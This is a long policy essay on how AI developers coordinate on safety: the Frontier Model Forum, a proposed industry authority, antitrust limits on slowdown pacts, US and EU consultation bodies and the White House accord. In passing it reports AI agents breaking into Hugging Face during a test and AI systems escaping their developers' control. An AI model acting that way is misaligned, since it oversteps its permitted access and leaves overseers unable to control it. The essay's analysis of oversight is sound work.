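One of the grants supported the Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio developed to find out whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in a virus laboratory. Experts checked its 322 questions, some of which use original photographs and micrographs. Safety teams and regulators can use the test. Outsiders can influence developers through such tests, because a company that runs a good one may find a danger it would otherwise have missed, though the company still decides what to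 do about the result.

The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, managed the fund until it announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum then took over and intends to spend the remaining money on narrowly defined projects that address urgent obstacles in safety research. A researcher who wants a grant must now apply to the association of the companies whose models she studies. There is no sign that the Forum has punished anyone for critical findings, but applicants may avoid topics they expect its members to dislike.

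Other outsiders attend as guests. Biosafety experts joined the Forum's staff and members at working-group meetings every two months, and the meetings informed three briefs. The annual report does not name these experts or record what they asked for. If the Forum ignores guests, they can only decline the next invitation, because they have no membership to resign, unlike Access Now in 2020.

Excluding critics has some advantages. Companies may share a dangerous jailbreak more readily with competitors who have signed a confidentiality agreement than with campaigners. And since the Forum doesn't claim to speak for civil society, outsiders lend their names to less of its work. But the Forum's idea of good practice can affect people who had no say in it. For example, it may count as industry consensus under California's SB 53, even though only the companies have to agree to it.

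### From Hassabis's proposal to a working group

The idea for SAFA came from Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind. In July 2026 he called for a US organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before public release. The Straits Times quoted him as saying the money would "likely mostly come from industry", because the organisation would need excellent technical staff and a lot of computing power. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) describes his proposal as a standards body with US government backing, either a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation like FINRA, which oversees US brokers.

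When OpenAI confirmed the plan on 15 September, its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the three companies had already been working together for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published his essay calling for the industry to slow down three days earlier, so the talks must have begun before it appeared.

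Most of what outsiders know about the plan comes from a 24 September report in The Information, which relied on unnamed people familiar with the plan. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a detailed Chinese account of that report by 李 (Li), says the companies first sought a joint framework with the government. The White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order, but the effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed new oversight. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

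Zuckerberg's and Huang's opposition is on record. The claim that their opposition stopped the order is based on The Information's sources, and Stan reports only that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration.

SAFA still had no confirmed launch by mid-October. President Trump had meanwhile created a federal task force on AI under Jay Clayton, who once chaired FINRA's supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Clayton cited finance as a field where regulators and companies had worked out risk models together, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* But Trump had ruled out federal AI regulation, so SAFA seems unlikely to get a supervisor like the SEC soon.

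### What the authority would do

According to The Information's sources, as relayed by Li, SAFA would support third-party tests of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, specify how companies should carry out voluntary promises they have already made, and certify independent auditors.

Certifying auditors could affect how strict audits are. If companies may choose any auditor, they can favour lenient ones. Common qualifications would limit this, but an authority run by the companies could also refuse to certify an auditor they found too strict.

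The working group disagrees about whether SAFA should test models itself. The US government already has a testing centre, but some in the industry doubt that it has the money and expertise to examine increasingly complex models. SAFA could add capacity or duplicate the centre's work. By running its own tests, SAFA would depend less on what its members choose to report and could discover things they did not know or had not disclosed. Testing would cost far more than the Forum's $3 million a year, and the members paying for it could cut the budget after a bad result.

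Stan notes that SAFA's enforcement powers remain undefined.

### How FINRA gets its powers

FINRA's power comes from a federal statute. Congress amended the Securities Exchange Act in 1938 so that associations of brokers could register with the SEC and regulate their members. FINRA is such an association, formed in 2007 when the brokers' existing association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. The Act requires a registered association to have rules that protect investors and to be able to discipline members who break them. SAFA would have no such statute, so its power would come from whatever contract or charter the companies signed.

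FINRA membership is in practice compulsory. A US firm that wants to trade securities for the public must, with narrow exceptions, belong to a registered association, and FINRA is the only general one, so a broker who thinks its rules are too strict can't leave and stay in the same business. By contrast, an AI company that refused to join SAFA, or later left, could still train and sell models.

FINRA's board has more public members than industry members. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rule changes and can amend the rules itself. It also inspects the organisation and reviews its penalties. Hassabis's proposal allowed for government backing of this kind, but the current plan leaves it out, so no official would be responsible for sending back a weak SAFA standard.

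FINRA can fine, suspend or expel firms, and it can bar individuals from the industry. Those it punishes can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Expulsion would have put the firm out of business, and the court thought a private organisation probably could not do that without prior government review.

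SAFA could set fines by contract, but a member will accept a penalty only if leaving would cost it more. As a hypothetical example, suppose membership is worth $100 million to a company because it reassures customers and gives access to shared warnings, and obeying a safety rule would delay a product and cost the company $80 million. The company would obey and also pay a fine of up to $20 million for an earlier violation. If the delay would cost $150 million, the company would leave even if there were no fine. FINRA can impose much more on its members because a broker that leaves loses its entire brokerage business, while a company that leaves SAFA loses only the benefits of membership.

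Customers, insurers or governments could make leaving SAFA more costly by insisting on certified models. If a large government buyer did so, membership would become nearly compulsory for some companies, even without a new statute.

### When competitors agree to slow down

Standards bodies routinely handle incident reports and auditor qualifications, but an agreement to develop AI more slowly is legally much riskier. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the US law firm Holland & Knight, explains two ways a court could judge such an agreement.

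Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing and restrictions on output, as illegal in themselves ("per se"). A plaintiff then needs to prove that the agreement existed but not that it did harm, and good intentions are no defence. For other agreements, courts weigh the benefits for competition against the harm under the "rule of reason". The outcome may therefore depend on whether a slowdown counts as an output restriction. AI companies would still sell customers as much access to their models as they wanted, but plaintiffs could argue that slower improvement gives customers less for their money.

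A safety justification may not help the companies even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids led to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because antitrust law is based on the assumption that competition serves the public, and the Court left exceptions to Congress. AI companies could try to distinguish their case by pointing out that an accident with a frontier model may harm people who never bought the model.

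The European Commission has also punished an agreement that limited technical progress. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required, a precedent that Loupia (2026) raises in *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence*. An agreement among AI companies to slow down would take a similar form, but its effect on the public may be quite different, because the carmakers held back a technology that protected the public, while the AI companies say they want time to improve such technology.

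A simple example shows why AI companies might need an agreement to slow down, and why courts distrust such agreements. Suppose two companies each gain 4 if both race ahead and 6 if both slow down, because accidents become rarer. If only one slows down, it gains 1 and its rival gains 8. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so they end up with 4 each unless they can make a binding agreement. Two shops that want to raise their prices can face the same payoffs, so a court cannot tell from the companies' wish to cooperate whether the public would gain.

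Four consumers have already filed a class action, submitted in California on 18 September, against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly. Stan reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports, and that the plaintiffs do not claim the safety concerns are fake. Amodei had written that some safety talks would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and two days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would not wait for one. The plaintiffs present this as evidence that both men knew the risk. The defendants may reply that companies can separately reach the same conclusion about danger, and that praising a rival's essay does not create a contract.

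SAFA would be safest if its standards did not govern the pace of development. Holland & Knight contrast a promise to slow down together with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. A rule requiring an auditor's certification before a member may continue training a model would fall between the two, because it is a safety standard but also an agreement among competitors on when all of them must stop.

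FINRA also has an advantage under antitrust law. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court allowed brokers' fixed commissions, which would normally be illegal price fixing, because Congress had given the SEC authority over them. So government supervision can protect an industry's joint rules from antitrust law as well as restrain the industry. A private SAFA would lack this protection, which gives the companies a self-interested reason to want federal oversight.

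By early October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration's term means that the companies want to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, also call the request "a ruse" and propose another way to structure safety talks. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies can already cooperate more on safety than the debate over an exemption suggests.

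If Miller is right, the companies could start with testing methods and incident reports now, and would need an exemption only for the slowdown. The scope of the exemption they request is also a clue to their motives. A temporary exemption for talks that officials attend would be hard to use against smaller rivals, while a broad one would leave much more room for abuse.

### Who could be left out

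Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the largest American AI companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. In a blog post quoted by The Straits Times, he agreed that AI needs guardrails but said the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting".

Gomez's concern is reasonable even if the founders of SAFA are sincere. A $10 million audit would take 10% of the annual revenue of a company that earns $100 million, but 0.02% of the revenue of one that earns $50 billion. SAFA could reduce this burden by applying its rules only to models with dangerous capabilities and by charging fees according to revenue. But the founders would set the capability threshold, and they are well placed to predict whether a competitor's next model will exceed it.

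Developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, might also have to follow rules they had no part in writing. Li reports that many of them, as well as Meta, are not expected to be part of SAFA's first round of evaluations but could come under its standards later if their models became capable enough. This matters for incident reporting, for example. A company that runs its models on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off a user, but the developer of an open model usually can't see what people do with their copies, so it couldn't follow a rule that assumes such monitoring.

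The founders could reply that this makes testing before release more important, because a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. This is a good reason to have tests, and also for SAFA to include open-model developers in designing the tests.

Meta objects to the whole approach. According to ETV Bharat, Zuckerberg argues that each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products, without a public or private body governing them all. Meta's membership of the Forum is consistent with this, because the Forum's reports leave each company free to decide. His argument is stronger for harms to a company's own customers, who can go elsewhere, than for accidents that affect outsiders. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test that Hugging Face had not chosen to take part in.

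If Meta stays out, SAFA could still improve safety at its members. But the members would fear falling behind a large competitor that ignored SAFA's rules, so they would probably want weaker rules.

It is also unclear whom the companies will recruit. For the leading posts, the working group has reportedly considered Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who ran Biden's science office; former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. The possible science advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano. Li cautions that the group had not yet approached everyone and that some might no longer be under consideration.

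Well-known people from both political parties would make SAFA look less controlled by the companies, but its actual independence would depend on who could dismiss them. Barnes and Christiano have expertise that a testing body would badly need. However, Barnes's organisation, METR, might want SAFA to certify it as an auditor, and Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. They could step aside from decisions about those organisations, but Christiano would then miss a large part of SAFA's work.

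Someone who took part in the Forum's work told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new organisation, which may not solve the problem. SAFA's supporters could answer that it would do things the Forum does not, such as certifying auditors. The criticism will be harder to answer if SAFA opens without the power to impose penalties.

### If the authority ignored its members

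A company that disagreed with SAFA could argue, refuse to comply or leave. Its influence would depend partly on the voting rule, which The Information's sources have not described. If only the three founders voted, majority rule would let any two impose a standard on the third, while a unanimity requirement would let each block a strict standard. Majority rule would therefore allow stricter standards but make it more likely that SAFA lost one of its three founders.

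An independent chair or science adviser would have no models or fees to withhold, but she could resign publicly, as nine members of Axon's ethics board did. Her resignation would hurt SAFA most in its first year, when it was still trying to earn trust. Before accepting the job, she might ask for a fixed term, a budget paid by the companies several years in advance, and the right to publish test results without their approval. A right to warn the government about a dangerous model would also help her if SAFA's members outvoted her.

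A company that left would still be bound at first by any SAFA standard it had written into its safety framework under SB 53. The law requires large developers to publish any significant change to their frameworks within 30 days, along with their reasons, so the company would at least have to explain publicly why it had dropped the standard.

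## US government consultation with AI developers

The US government was consulting AI developers through its own bodies well before three of the developers began planning a standards authority. Its 2024 consortium admitted more than 200 organisations, including campaign groups, universities and a trade union institute. By December 2026, the government was setting the timetable for its main safety agreement with only six companies.

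### Joining the AI Safety Institute Consortium

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and his administration then set up an AI Safety Institute within NIST, part of the Commerce Department, to test advanced models and write guidance on them. NIST also invited organisations to join a consortium that would support the institute. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023) required applicants to send a letter describing their intended role and the expertise or technology they would bring. NIST promised to select from complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis, which gave it less freedom to choose sympathetic critics than Google or OpenAI had when they appointed their councils.

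NIST received more than 600 letters by mid-January 2024 and launched the consortium on 8 February with over 200 members. The first members included Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Bank of America and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour (NIST, 2024). The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest US trade union federation, joined as a provisional member. Membership later grew to more than 280.

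Each member signed a cooperative research and development agreement, a type of contract that lets a federal laboratory work with outsiders. By law, the laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but it can't pay its partners. Members therefore had to fund their own staff time, which is easier for a large developer than for a small campaign group, so not everyone was equally able to take part even though admission was open.

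NIST's plans for the consortium included guidance on testing models for harmful capabilities, authenticating digital content, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. NIST also wanted to study how people make sense of AI in different settings. In 2024 the members divided into five working groups on generative AI risks, synthetic content, capability evaluations, red-teaming, and safety and security.

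### What civil society members could do

Civil society members could supply evidence, comment on methods and argue with the developers' technical staff. The founding notice, in which NIST warned that it might not use everything members offered, gave them no vote on what NIST published. Many still joined with high hopes. Beth Barnes of METR told NIST that she was "very excited" to support its work on evaluations. The Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit that advises on science policy, announced its membership on the day of the launch and said it was proud to "help shape frameworks" for AI safety (FAS, 2024).

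Serena Oduro of Data & Society, a research institute, attended NIST's November 2023 workshop to plan the consortium. NIST had proposed a working group on society and technology. Oduro asked NIST to have all the groups consider civil society's concerns as well, because bias and discrimination can arise in every kind of AI testing. According to Oduro's *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America’s Most Vulnerable* (2025), NIST did not take up her request and turned the society and technology group into the one on safety and security.

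This is one participant's account, and NIST may have thought that fewer topics would make the work more manageable. But the result was the opposite of what Oduro wanted, and it is easier to check than the outcome of most advice in this field because she made a specific request in front of other participants.

The consortium's effect on published guidance is harder to isolate, because NIST issued the main documents of this period under its own name or the institute's. In July 2024, for example, the institute released draft guidelines on managing the risk that people misuse powerful models. After public comments, it published a revised draft in January 2025 with more advice on biological, chemical and cyber risks. Anyone could comment on the first draft, so a revision that matched a member's request would not show that membership had helped.

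### The Homeland Security board

Biden's order also told the Department of Homeland Security to set up an AI Safety and Security Board. Alejandro Mayorkas, the secretary at the time, announced its 22 members in April 2024. Thirteen were company executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Google's parent company. Some businesses that mainly use AI also had seats, such as Delta Air Lines and the oil company Occidental Petroleum. The rest of the members included researchers, elected officials and leaders of civil rights organisations. Mayorkas deliberately left out social media companies, including Meta.

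The board advised on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems. In November 2024 it produced its only framework, which set out voluntary responsibilities for cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. The framework recommended that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and support independent assessments of models that posed a heightened risk to infrastructure. The leading developers on the board already ran tests of this kind under their own safety policies, so following the advice required few changes from them.

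On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, the department ended the membership of everyone on its advisory committees, before the board could find out whether anyone had followed its guidance.

### How an administration can close or redirect a body

A president can issue an executive order without Congress, and the next president can revoke it the same way. Trump repealed Biden's AI order within hours of taking office, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). The repeal ended a binding requirement that companies share safety data on advanced systems with the government.

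Members of the Homeland Security board had no legal right to keep their seats. Mayorkas had created the board under a general power to set up advisory committees, so his successor could end the appointments with a memo. The members included some of the country's most powerful executives, who had no formal way to block the decision but can still contact the White House directly. The civil rights leaders on the board probably lost more, because it had given them regular meetings with those executives and the secretary.

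The consortium was harder to abolish because NIST's authority to do research and sign agreements with partners comes from statutes, which a president can't repeal. But NIST could still change the consortium's purpose. On 29 May 2026, it renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and said that it would concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, including the use of American AI technology. Existing members did not have to reapply, but they had to sign an amendment accepting the changes, and any that refused would presumably lose their place. FedScoop described the new scope as a continuation of the government's move away from safety.

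Some safety work continued under the new name. One of the six task groups deals with chemical and biological security, and another covers biased and otherwise flawed output from language models. NIST runs the language model group with IARPA, an agency that funds research for US intelligence, to make the models reliable for intelligence analysis, whereas Oduro had been worried about discrimination against the public. If the consortium takes on research related to national security, NIST will choose the participants at its sole discretion, according to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider*.

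The amendment also restricts what members may say publicly about the consortium. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, members can use a short text written by NIST and repost NIST's announcements. An organisation that plans to publish an opinion piece should send NIST the draft for clearance. Some of this is justified, because a company might otherwise imply that the government had endorsed its product. But the same restriction makes it difficult for a campaign group to tell the public that the consortium ignored its advice. Access Now published its reasons for leaving the Partnership on AI. A member that wanted to do the same on leaving this consortium would first have to ask its lawyers whether the restriction still applied after it left.

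### A testing centre with three names

In February 2025, observers feared that layoffs would severely weaken the AI Safety Institute, although the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had praised NIST's work on AI at his confirmation hearing (Fortune, 2025). Lutnick kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June, saying, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards."

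Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* lists the centre's new tasks, which include making voluntary agreements with developers, testing models for capabilities that might threaten national security, and looking for hidden vulnerabilities in foreign systems. Lutnick also directed the centre to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. These tasks could conflict, because if the centre found a serious danger in an American model, its findings would help the foreign regulators it was supposed to resist.

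By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The new name follows a 29 September executive order in which Trump told the government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allowed, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published on 8 November, puts the centre's annual budget at $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre had no permanent head. One director was hired and fired within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months, leaving the head of NIST to run the centre as well. It had also stopped publishing its research. In August members of Congress began asking why, and by then OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

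Officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press (AP). The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre. Some critics fear the centre will alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it prominence and money.

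Both predictions could come true, leaving the centre with a larger budget and results that nobody outside the government sees. Publishing the results would be a better safeguard than moving the staff back, because officials would find it harder to soften a finding that independent researchers could check.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump had asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" after reports of AI systems escaping their developers' control. He described the accord as morally binding, but it is not a law. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, interprets it as a decision to stick with self-regulation.

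The companies agreed to four layers of controls and audits, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The companies had no deadlines until they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force, which had adopted its charter in October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The dates below come from the White House's account of the December meeting, reported by CNA (2026).

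| Layer | What each company agreed to do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and keep them from breaking into other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Have an outsider assess whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
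| Independent board committee | Oversee the controls and receive reports from the team and the auditor | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

If every company keeps to the accord's terms, an outsider will check controls that some developers have so far assessed mostly by themselves. But a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who has not yet examined any models. As Business Standard notes, the accord also sets no common testing method and names no common auditor. The companies will meet regularly to work out standards, which is also the purpose of the authority that three of them are planning.

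The choice of method could determine what an auditor finds. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, gave the Associated Press the example of an AI agent that books a flight. A test that checks only whether the agent booked the right flight would miss a serious mistake it made in the process. To find the mistake, the auditor would need a record of every step the agent took, and the company decides whether to provide that record.

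The accord is closer to Mark Zuckerberg's position than to the positions of those who wanted a common regulator. The signatories declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", much as he had argued. He called the accord a significant positive step, and its terms required few concessions that Meta had opposed. Zuckerberg may have persuaded the administration, or it may already have shared his view.

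### What a company risks by missing a date

Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the accord contains no penalty for missing a date. The public might not hear about a missed date, because the internal team and the auditor report to the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish what they find. In November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance, though the task force's meeting in December suggests that it will at least keep asking about it.

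The greater risk for a signatory may come from Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and that incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate technology companies, including AI developers. The new chairs take over in January, between the two deadlines. A committee could demand the auditor's contract or the minutes of the board committee, and a company that had missed a deadline might have to explain why under oath. Investigators could then use the accord as a list of what to ask for, although its drafters probably did not intend that.

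Congress would find it harder to turn the accord into law. Trump could veto the bill, and Democrats could not override him without Republican votes. They hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber.

A company might also be liable under laws against deceptive advertising if it told customers that an independent auditor was checking its models when it had not hired one. A company that admitted it was late would avoid this risk. Since the accord attaches no penalty to lateness, the law may do more to keep announcements truthful than to make companies act on time.

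### Who was not at the table

The White House named six companies and its own officials as participants in the December meeting, but no civil society groups. Amazon and Microsoft belong to the Frontier Model Forum but did not sign the accord, so the accord's promises do not cover every company the industry counts as a frontier developer.

The government consulted a similar group earlier in the year. It discussed draft rules for voluntary testing of frontier models with staff from Nvidia, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Asianet Newsable's *Jamie Dimon Reportedly Wants Banks, Tech Giants, Utilities, And Other Sectors*. The draft was expected to exempt American open-weight models, and Nvidia and Meta stood to gain because both release such models. An academic or campaigner at those discussions could have argued against the exemption.

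On 19 November, FedEx, GE Aerospace, General Motors, JPMorgan Chase, Pfizer, John Deere and United Airlines launched America's AI Deployer Council, a group of businesses that use AI. They wrote in an open letter that corporate America had "so far been left out of the conversation" (Mills, 2026, *Corporate America demands a stronger voice on AI*). Their adviser, John Bailey, gave the example of safety incidents, which AI developers have to report to regulators but not to the businesses that use the models. A bank might therefore keep relying on a model to detect fraud for weeks after the developer had told officials about a flaw in it.

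The council's complaint is slightly overstated. According to CNA's *JPMorgan CEO Dimon leads new cross-industry effort to tackle AI risks*, the government launched Gold Eagle in July, an initiative in which developers, operators of critical infrastructure and federal agencies share information about vulnerabilities that AI models discover. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, was also recruiting more than 40 companies for a group that would work with the administration on AI risks. But hearing about a vulnerability is different from helping to decide when a developer must disclose one. Two weeks after the council's launch, the government set the accord's dates with the signatories alone.

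These companies would be poor substitutes for civil society, even if they got their seat. They want developers to share more information, which would also make the public safer. But Bailey told Mills that shutting down a model abruptly after an incident could create new risks for businesses that had built it into critical systems. This is a reasonable worry for an airline, and a regulator should consider it, but someone the model might harm could still prefer an immediate shutdown. The council also hopes to improve public opinion of AI, so it has little reason to dwell on dangers that do not affect its members' operations.

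### Voluntary commitments and their critics

The Trump administration wants to keep the United States ahead in AI and fears that heavy regulation would slow American companies. A voluntary agreement can also take effect faster than a law. The six signatories had about three months from signing the accord to its first deadline, and Congress could easily have spent that long on hearings. The accord also leaves room for legal requirements later, because the signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Trying the controls first could show legislators which ones work.

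Biden's administration also relied heavily on voluntary commitments. Leading developers promised to share details of their models and follow the administration's testing guidelines. The approach therefore has support beyond one party, and it got Meta to accept outside audits that the company might have fought in Congress. The two administrations differed more in the institutions they built to support the promises. Under Biden, a testing institute and a consortium with hundreds of members were meant to work out how to test models well. By late 2026 the institute's successor was publishing nothing, and a company could keep its promises under the accord without dealing with the consortium.

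Critics think voluntary checks are too weak when the company controls the evaluator. The Associated Press points out that AI companies can limit an independent evaluator's access or stop using it. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked what role was left for government testing if companies set up their own evaluations and hired their own evaluators. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice objected to the secrecy, arguing that officials should openly explain decisions of such public consequence and were not doing so. Another critic, Caroline Siegel Singh, works on AI at the Federation of American Scientists, which joined the consortium in 2024. She hoped that nonpartisan experts would make these decisions.

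The December meeting illustrated Toh's objection. AI companies had recently made discoveries that bear on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online payments and messages private. After the meeting, the White House said that the task force and the companies agreed these discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The testing centre had published no assessment to compare with this statement, so the public had to take the word of the government and the companies that made the discoveries. The statement may be correct, and there can be good reasons to keep the details secret.

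The Associated Press contrasts AI with cars, which government researchers crash into walls before sharing the results and setting national standards. The contrast is a little smaller than it first appears, because US carmakers certify their own vehicles and can sell them without a regulator's approval. However, they all certify against the same legal standards, and the regulator can buy a car, test it and order a recall if it fails. An AI company that audits itself under the accord chooses its own auditor and method, and no federal agency can order it to withdraw a model because it failed.

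## How the European Union drafted its code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union has also asked AI developers to sign a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Unlike the White House accord, the code is backed by a law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, invited nearly 1,000 participants to help draft it in 2024 and 2025. An earlier EU consultation on AI, in 2018 and 2019, had no legal backing, and some of its members thought companies had removed the most important parts.

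### The expert group and its red lines

The Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI had 52 members. In slides for the European Parliament, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2019), himself a member, counted 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. According to Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines*, industry had 26 members, half the group, if trade associations are included.

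The group asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the retailer Zalando, to define uses of AI that Europe should never allow. After several workshops, they proposed ruling out research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification by face recognition, and covert AI systems. Metzinger said that industry members then pressed the group to delete the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable" from the whole document. The published guidelines use the terms "concerns" and "tensions" instead. Under them, developers should weigh and document their trade-offs, so a developer could proceed with a use that Metzinger wanted to prohibit as long as it wrote down its reasons.

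Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC, another member, gave a similar account. She said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, who heads the technology lobby DigitalEurope, had made sure the term "red lines" was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment on this to Klöver and Fanta, but in Wired's *Como las Empresas de Tecnología están configurando las reglas* she called the group's work balanced. In DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), she praised the result as the work of "a very diverse multi-stakeholder group".

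Two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, also had material cut. Metzinger and others had written a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems becoming so intelligent that they escape human control. Dignum and Floridi threatened to leave the group if these concerns stayed in, so the group cut the section down to a footnote recording that many members considered such risks unrealistic. Floridi had wanted to stay on Google's council and argue, but here he threatened to leave. The threat worked because the group needed its members' names on a common text, and a member could have used the same threat to get a warning included.

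Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise he was "not proud" of but still the best in the world on the subject, in extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre as *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*. In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper on AI policy without waiting for the group's final results. Metzinger and fellow member Mark Coeckelbergh wrote in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that members had to read about the White Paper in the press, and concluded that the group's few ethicists had been "nothing but a fig leaf".

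But the guidelines did not prevent legislation. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, bans social scoring, restricts live face recognition by police in public places, and requires many AI systems to disclose that they are not human. It exempts military uses, so it does not cover autonomous weapons. Legislators thus adopted part of what the expert group had dropped. Metzinger's list may have helped, but Members of the European Parliament and groups such as Access Now had also campaigned for bans. The guidelines may also have delayed legislation, because the group suspended its talks on legislation in November 2018 to finish them in time.

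### What the code is for

The AI Act requires every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, called a "provider", to document the model and have a copyright policy. Providers whose models could pose "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

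These duties are broad, and the Act doesn't specify what makes a risk assessment good enough. European standards bodies are to settle such details later, and companies can follow the code until then. The European AI Office (2024), the part of the Commission that supervises these models, explained in its call for participants that a provider could use the code to demonstrate compliance or choose "alternative adequate means". It also set a deadline of nine months. Eunews reported during the drafting that the Commission could write common rules for providers itself if it found the code unsatisfactory.

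### Who took part in the drafting

The AI Office accepted every eligible applicant. The plenary met online for the first time on 30 September 2024 and split into four working groups, covering transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance. Participants could comment at meetings or in writing within two weeks, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

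The AI Office also appointed independent experts to chair the groups and write the text. The chairs responsible for safety were Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake. One of their vice-chairs, Anka Reuel, had co-written the paper on ethics boards. These experts had more power than most of the advisers described so far, because a participant's comment could affect the code only if a chair took it up. But the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, would decide whether the finished code was adequate.

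Model providers could attend the plenary, but they also had their own workshops with the chairs in each drafting round. The Commission justified this by calling them the "main addressees" of the code. The first workshop took place on 23 October 2024, two weeks before the first draft was due. In the plenary, by contrast, 1,000 people divided evenly among four groups would each have had less than half a minute to speak in a two-hour meeting.

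### Fundamental rights, draft by draft

Civil society organisations wanted every provider of an advanced model to assess its risks to fundamental rights, such as privacy and equal treatment. They began in a fairly strong position. The first draft, of November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination as one of six systemic risks, according to DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft*.

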